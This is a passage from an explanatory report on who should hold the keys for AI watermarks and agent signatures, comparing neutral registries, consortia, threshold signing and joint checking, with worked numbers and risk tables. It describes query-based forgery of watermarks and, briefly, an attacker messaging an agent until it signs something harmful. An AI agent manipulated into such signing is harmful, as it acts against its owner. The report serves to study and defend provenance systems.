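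Requests from abroad are harder to handle. If Bruno lives in France and his agent criticises a foreign ruler, that ruler's prosecutors may call the criticism a crime and ask the French authority for Bruno's name. He et al. argue that countries with strong courts should refuse requests that don't meet their own legal standards, and predict that agent commerce will split along this line. Refusal would protect critics but leave some victims of fraud without help. A Brazilian shop cheated by an agent registered in China has no agreed procedure for getting the owner's name, because there is no treaty yet on recognising agent identities.

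If companies keep the records, their home governments can obtain them more easily than other governments can. The US CLOUD Act, for instance, lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad.

### Which safeguards have been tried?

Anonymous signing is the part of group signatures that has had the most practical use. *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026) lists corporate communication and remote attestation as uses of group signatures. In remote attestation, a device proves that its hardware or software is genuine. However, the common attestation schemes leave out the opening authority, so their success is little evidence of whether such an authority would behave well.

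Courts have long ordered companies to name customers, and in many countries people can appeal to a judge. But court oversight doesn't keep the records safe, and the Salt Typhoon hackers stole information about such requests.

When He and colleagues wrote in July 2026, China's division between two agencies had only been tested internally, and a public launch was planned for the third quarter. They promised to report how often authorities had traced someone, even if the number was zero, but warned that rules on government data might prevent this. An independent oversight body, expiry dates for tracing powers and regular public statistics were still only their recommendations. The A-corp register is also only a proposal, so nobody knows how well a registrar would keep owners' names from officials who had no right to them.

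## Shared and neutral key holders, and the four arrangements compared

China's tracing system divides its records between two agencies, but AI companies don't share their watermark keys. Since 2024, researchers and regulators have proposed involving a neutral body, a consortium or several holders who must act together, but hardly any of these arrangements exist yet.

### A neutral body for watermarks

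In January 2024 Srinivasan proposed a trusted organisation that would keep a public register of detectors, so that people could find and query them all at once. It would also take over a detector if the company behind it closed. In a more ambitious version, the organisation would run the detectors itself, but companies would have to give it the secrets behind their watermarks. Srinivasan suggested ICANN, which looks after the key to the internet's directory, as a model.

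The organisation could charge for each query, partly to deter attackers who keep editing a text until it gets the result they want, but the right price would be hard to find. A forgery by Pang and colleagues' method takes about 600 queries, so at one cent a query it would cost $6, which would deter few people. At $1 a query it would cost $600, but a school checking 1,000 essays would pay $1,000. The EU's Code has since ruled out most such fees for the companies that sign it.

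A body that ran every detector would also be an obvious target for thieves. Srinivasan wanted each model to have its own watermark, so that one theft wouldn't compromise the others, but separate watermarks help little if all the secrets are in one place. A register is safer because it only needs to list where the detectors are.

But a register can't solve the problem of open models, which anyone can download and run. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that run the same open model and mark its output with their own keys. Software could use a register to query all hundred detectors, but their false alarms would add up. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent texts, the chance that at least one flags an innocent text rises from 18% with 20 detectors to 63% with a hundred.

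The hundred companies could share a key, so one test would cover them all. But if each had a 5% yearly chance of leaking it, a leak within a year would be over 99% likely. Hof points out that after a leak, people can no longer rely on either a positive or a negative result.

*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* proposes leaving the keys with the companies and having outsiders test the detectors. NIST would certify watermarks and keep a register of them, while a consortium developed the tests. Accredited auditors would get a fixed number of queries to each detector, which would stay under the company's control. American, European and Chinese authorities would recognise one another's audits, as members of the Common Criteria agreement do for the security of computer products. That precedent is not very encouraging, because China isn't a member and the agreement covers only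 fairly basic levels of assurance.

Such audits would be an improvement. They would reveal a detector that often made mistakes, though they would probably miss a single false answer given in a lawsuit. In September 2026 Nemecek and colleagues found that nobody could yet conduct or accredit them. A writer wrongly flagged by a detector could challenge the result only through the tools of the company that had produced it.

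### What a consortium could change

The first draft of the EU's Code, from December 2025, included a request for advice on creating "shared aggregated verifier(s)", according to *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati* (2025). The final version, by Bontcheva and colleagues, made a consortium's detector one of the ways to meet the February 2027 deadline. Google's portal is the closest thing to a shared verifier so far, but Google runs it. Massin (2026), who works for Google, writes that the company wants the whole industry to adopt "interoperable watermarking tools using SynthID". If the industry did, people would have fewer detectors to try but would depend more on one company.

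A consortium that Google didn't control would still have to decide where to keep the keys. If each member kept its own and the shared detector only forwarded requests, a member could still lie about its own marks. If the members deposited their keys with the consortium, its staff could forge any member's marks. So a consortium would make checking more convenient, but not necessarily more trustworthy.

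The public registry that Fu and colleagues designed avoids this choice. It contains signed records and no secrets, so any library could keep a copy. However, their watermark isn't yet secure enough to rely on.

### Giving outsiders their own checking keys

A company could also let outsiders it chooses check its marks. In *Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* (2024), the company marks a text using its secret key and the public keys of its chosen detectors. Each detector can then check the text alone with its own secret key. A company might choose a court laboratory, a press association and a foreign regulator, and a reader could ask whichever they trusted most. But the company has to choose them before it writes the text, so a regulator that joined in 2027 couldn't check texts from 2026.

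*Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* warns that outsiders with checking keys could use them to remove marks, check texts they have no right to check or build profiles of users. It proposes a key that works only on texts with certain attributes. For example, a French regulator's key might detect only texts that the company generated for customers in France. Every other marked text would look unmarked to the regulator. This limits the damage from a stolen key but makes a negative result harder to interpret.

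### Signing without putting the key together

Unlike those two designs, threshold signing requires the holders to cooperate. A set number of them must take part to sign a file, and none of them has the whole key. Suppose there are two holders who must both take part, and the numbers are the same as before (modulus 17, base 3, private key 9 and public key 14). One holder has 2 and the other has 7, which add up to the private key, 9.

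1. Each holder picks a random number and publishes 3 to that power, modulo 17. One picks 1 and publishes 3, and the other picks 3 and publishes 10.
2. They multiply the two published numbers and get 13 modulo 17.
3. They hash the file together with the 13. Suppose the result is 2.
4. Each multiplies their piece of the key by 2 and adds their random number. The holder of 2 gets 5, and the holder of 7 gets 17, which is 1 modulo 16.
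5. They add the 5 and the 1 to get 6. The signature is (13, 6).

To check the signature, software computes 3⁶ and 13 × 14², which both equal 15 modulo 17. Someone with the whole key could have made the same signature, so existing software can check it without changes.

If any three of five holders can sign, each of the five has a Shamir share of the key. The three who sign multiply their shares by weights that depend on which three they are. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 3, −3 and 1. Real schemes need further precautions, because a dishonest holder could exploit this simple version by running many signing sessions at once. The holders can also generate their shares jointly, so the whole key never exists on any machine.

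FROST, a scheme of this kind that the Internet Research Task Force published in 2024, requires two rounds of messages. If a round trip between the most distant holders takes 150 milliseconds, a signature takes about 0.3 seconds plus a short computing time. In 2017 the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell reported that two cloud machines could jointly produce a popular type of signature, which is harder to divide than FROST's, in about 37 milliseconds.

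Some companies that store cryptocurrency for customers already use threshold signing. It could also produce signatures for content credentials and agents, but no large AI company appears to use it for either.

Threshold signing protects a key better against theft than against misuse. If the holders automatically sign every picture a company sends them, they would also sign whatever an intruder on the company's servers sends, as DigiNotar's module did. The method therefore suits a rarely used master key better than a key that signs every picture.

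### Checking a watermark jointly

Sharing a secret-key watermark is harder, because a checker has to find out which words the key favours without learning the key. *VOW* shows how one company can answer this without even seeing the text. For each word, in outline and with the same small numbers:

1. The checker hashes the word and the two before it to a number, say 5.
2. The checker disguises the 5 by raising it to a random power, say 3, which gives 6 modulo 17, and sends the 6 to the company.
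3. The company raises 6 to the power of its secret key, 9, and returns the result, 11. It adds a proof that it used the key it had committed to.
4. The checker removes the disguise by raising 11 to the power of 11, because 3 × 11 is 1 modulo 16. This gives 12, which is what 5⁹ would have given.
5. A final hash of the 12 determines whether the word is favoured, and the checker counts the favoured words.

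In tests, the method detected 99.4% of marked 200-token texts and wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked texts. Checking 500 tokens took 62 milliseconds of computing, and the messages were about 13.5 times the size of the text. The checker can later show the record to a court, which can confirm the result without the company's help. Like other text watermarks, this one rarely survives paraphrasing.

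In VOW only the company has the key, but several holders could share the third step. If two holders have key shares of 2 and 7, then, working modulo 17, one raises 6 to the power of 2 and gets 2, and the other raises 6 to the power of 7 and gets 14. Multiplying these results gives 11, as before. With three holders out of five, the messages would still be small, at perhaps 40 times the size of the text. Cryptographers have designed similar divided calculations to protect passwords, but nobody appears to have built one for watermarks. In October 2025 *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* still listed decentralised checking as an open question.

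Joint checking would have limited benefit even if somebody built it. VOW's proof already stops a single company from passing off a false result, so extra holders would mainly help if the company refused to answer or closed. The company would still need the whole key to mark its texts. If it instead had to consult the other holders before choosing each word, a 50-millisecond delay per word would add 25 seconds to a 500-word answer. Holders in the same building could reply much faster, but one burglary or court order could then reach them all.

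Joint checking would not stop forgery either. *VOW* describes a forger who writes with an ordinary language model and asks the service whether the model's most likely next word is favoured. If it isn't, the forger asks about the second most likely word and uses that one if it is favoured. Forging a text with 300 word combinations to check took about 450 queries, and all 1,000 forgeries passed. Because the queries are disguised, the service can recognise the forger only by how often they ask.

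### Three holders out of five

Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of a theft each year and is unavailable 5% of the time. The table shows how often a thief could use the key and how often its rightful holders would be unable to use it.

| Arrangement | Thief can use the key within a year | Holders can't use the key at a given moment |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Five holders with full copies | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
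| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Any four of five | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

With full copies, the risk of theft is 1 − 0.95⁵. With three of five, it is the chance that thieves steal from exactly three holders (10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%) plus the much smaller chances that they steal from four or five. The two columns match for three of five because it takes three thefts to use the key and three absences to block it.

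The 0.12% covers only one year. If the holders keep the same shares for ten years, each has a 40% chance of having its share stolen, and the chance that thieves collect at least three shares rises to 32%.

The holders can prevent this by refreshing their shares every year. In the earlier example, three holders had 8, 11 and 14, which lie on the line 5 + 3x. They can add 4, 8 and 12, which lie on the line 4x, to get 12, 2 and 9 modulo 17. The secret is still 5. But a thief who stole the first holder's 8 last year and steals the second holder's 2 this year has points from different lines, and combining them gives 14 instead of 5. With a yearly refresh, the ten-year risk is about 1.2%.

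Shared weaknesses are harder to remove. If there is also a 1% yearly chance that thieves find a flaw in software that all five holders run, the total risk for one year rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Nearly all of that total comes from the software flaw, and adding more holders who run the same software won't reduce that risk.

In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, although several people had to approve the transfer. The thieves had tampered with the web page that the approvers used, so it showed them a harmless transfer while they signed a different one. Having separate keys didn't help the approvers because they relied on the same page.

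A common cloud or government has the same effect. If three of the five holders are in the United States, American courts can order those three to use the key, or forbid them to. A sensible rule would allow no more than two holders to depend on the same government, cloud or software. Two holders can't use the key alone, and if both fail, the other three can still use it. The five holders would then need to come from at least three countries, but the rule would not protect against governments that cooperate.

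### Six events under four arrangements

The table below covers marks on content. The provider-held and escrowed columns are for a secret-key watermark. The publicly verifiable column is for a signature or a public-key watermark whose marking key stays with the company. The multiparty column is for an arrangement in which three of five independent holders act together to sign files or to check a watermark in the way just described.

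| Event | Provider-held | Escrowed | Publicly verifiable | Multiparty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key is stolen | The thief can forge and remove marks | The same, with two places to steal from | The thief can forge; time-stamps can protect older signatures | A thief needs three shares to sign, but only the company's copy to forge a watermark |
| A government orders a false result | Outsiders can't tell | An agent abroad could contradict the result | Anyone can repeat the check | The holders' proofs expose a false result, but three holders can refuse to answer |
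| The company closes | Checking stops unless somebody takes over the detector | The agent can continue | Anyone can continue | Any three holders can continue |
| A checker in a rival country doubts the answer | They have to trust the company | They have to trust the company or the agent | They can check for themselves | They can check the proofs |
| An attacker sends many queries | The company can limit them | The company and the agent can limit them | Nobody can limit them | The holders can limit them but can't read them |
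| An innocent writer is accused | They need the company's help | They can ask the agent for a second test | They can repeat the test themselves | They can ask the holders for a test with proofs |

**Theft.** If the company and its escrow agent each have a 5% yearly risk of theft, the chance that a thief steals at least one copy of the key is 9.75%. For a watermark, multiparty checking doesn't reduce the company's own 5% risk, because the company still has the whole key. With a signature, nobody needs to hold the whole key, so the risk can fall to 0.12%.

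Public checking and proofs protect the result of a test, but they don't guarantee that the mark was accurate. A government could order a company to sign a fake photograph as genuine, and the signature would still pass wherever it was checked. Independent holders in several countries could refuse to sign it, if they looked at what they were signing.

The foreign checker has a similar problem, because even a valid proof doesn't show whose key it is or whether the company also used other keys.

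**Many queries.** Unlimited testing helps people forge a statistical watermark, but not a signature.

**A false accusation.** Retesting doesn't help a writer whose text matches a watermark by chance, because the same key and threshold will produce the same match. Like the student accused by a university, the writer needs to try the detector on other texts. Unless the detector is public, somebody has to give the accused the same access as the accuser. Public signatures largely avoid this problem because they practically never match by chance.

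### The same events for an agent

A website checks an agent's signature with a public key, so there is no secret detector whose results a government could order falsified or an attacker could learn from. The arrangements differ mainly in who can sign.

A host can replace a lost or stolen key, so an escrowed copy has almost no benefit, as with other signing keys. Splitting the key would make it harder to steal, but a delay of 0.3 seconds on every request would add 30 seconds to a task that loads 100 pages one after another. Splitting would make more sense for the key a person uses to authorise large payments. Ana's phone could hold one piece and her bank the other, so that someone who stole her phone couldn't sign a new permission alone.

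A government could order the host to sign a message that the agent never sent, or order the keeper of a list to remove the agent. Splitting the signing key between countries protects against a forged message but not against removal. A website abroad can verify the signature itself but still has to decide whose list to trust.

If the host closes, its agents need new identifiers. With Web Bot Auth, the old public key may disappear along with the host's website. A hotel that might have to prove who made a booking should therefore store a copy of the key with the signed request.

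An attacker who sends an agent thousands of messages might get it to sign something harmful, even though the attacker won't learn its signing key. Spending limits on the agent's wallet do more to prevent harmful signatures than dividing the key among holders who sign automatically.

Unlike an innocent writer, an innocent owner of an agent is probably facing a real signature, and the dispute is about who told the agent to act. An escrowed copy of the key would make this harder to settle, because the custodian could also have made the signature. With a split key, each holder has a separate record of what they were asked to sign, and a court could compare these records.

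Agents also write e-mails, which can carry both a text watermark and a signature. Milis and colleagues suggest that a public detector would let recipients check these messages. The watermark would indicate which company's model wrote the message, and the signature would show which agent or host sent it.
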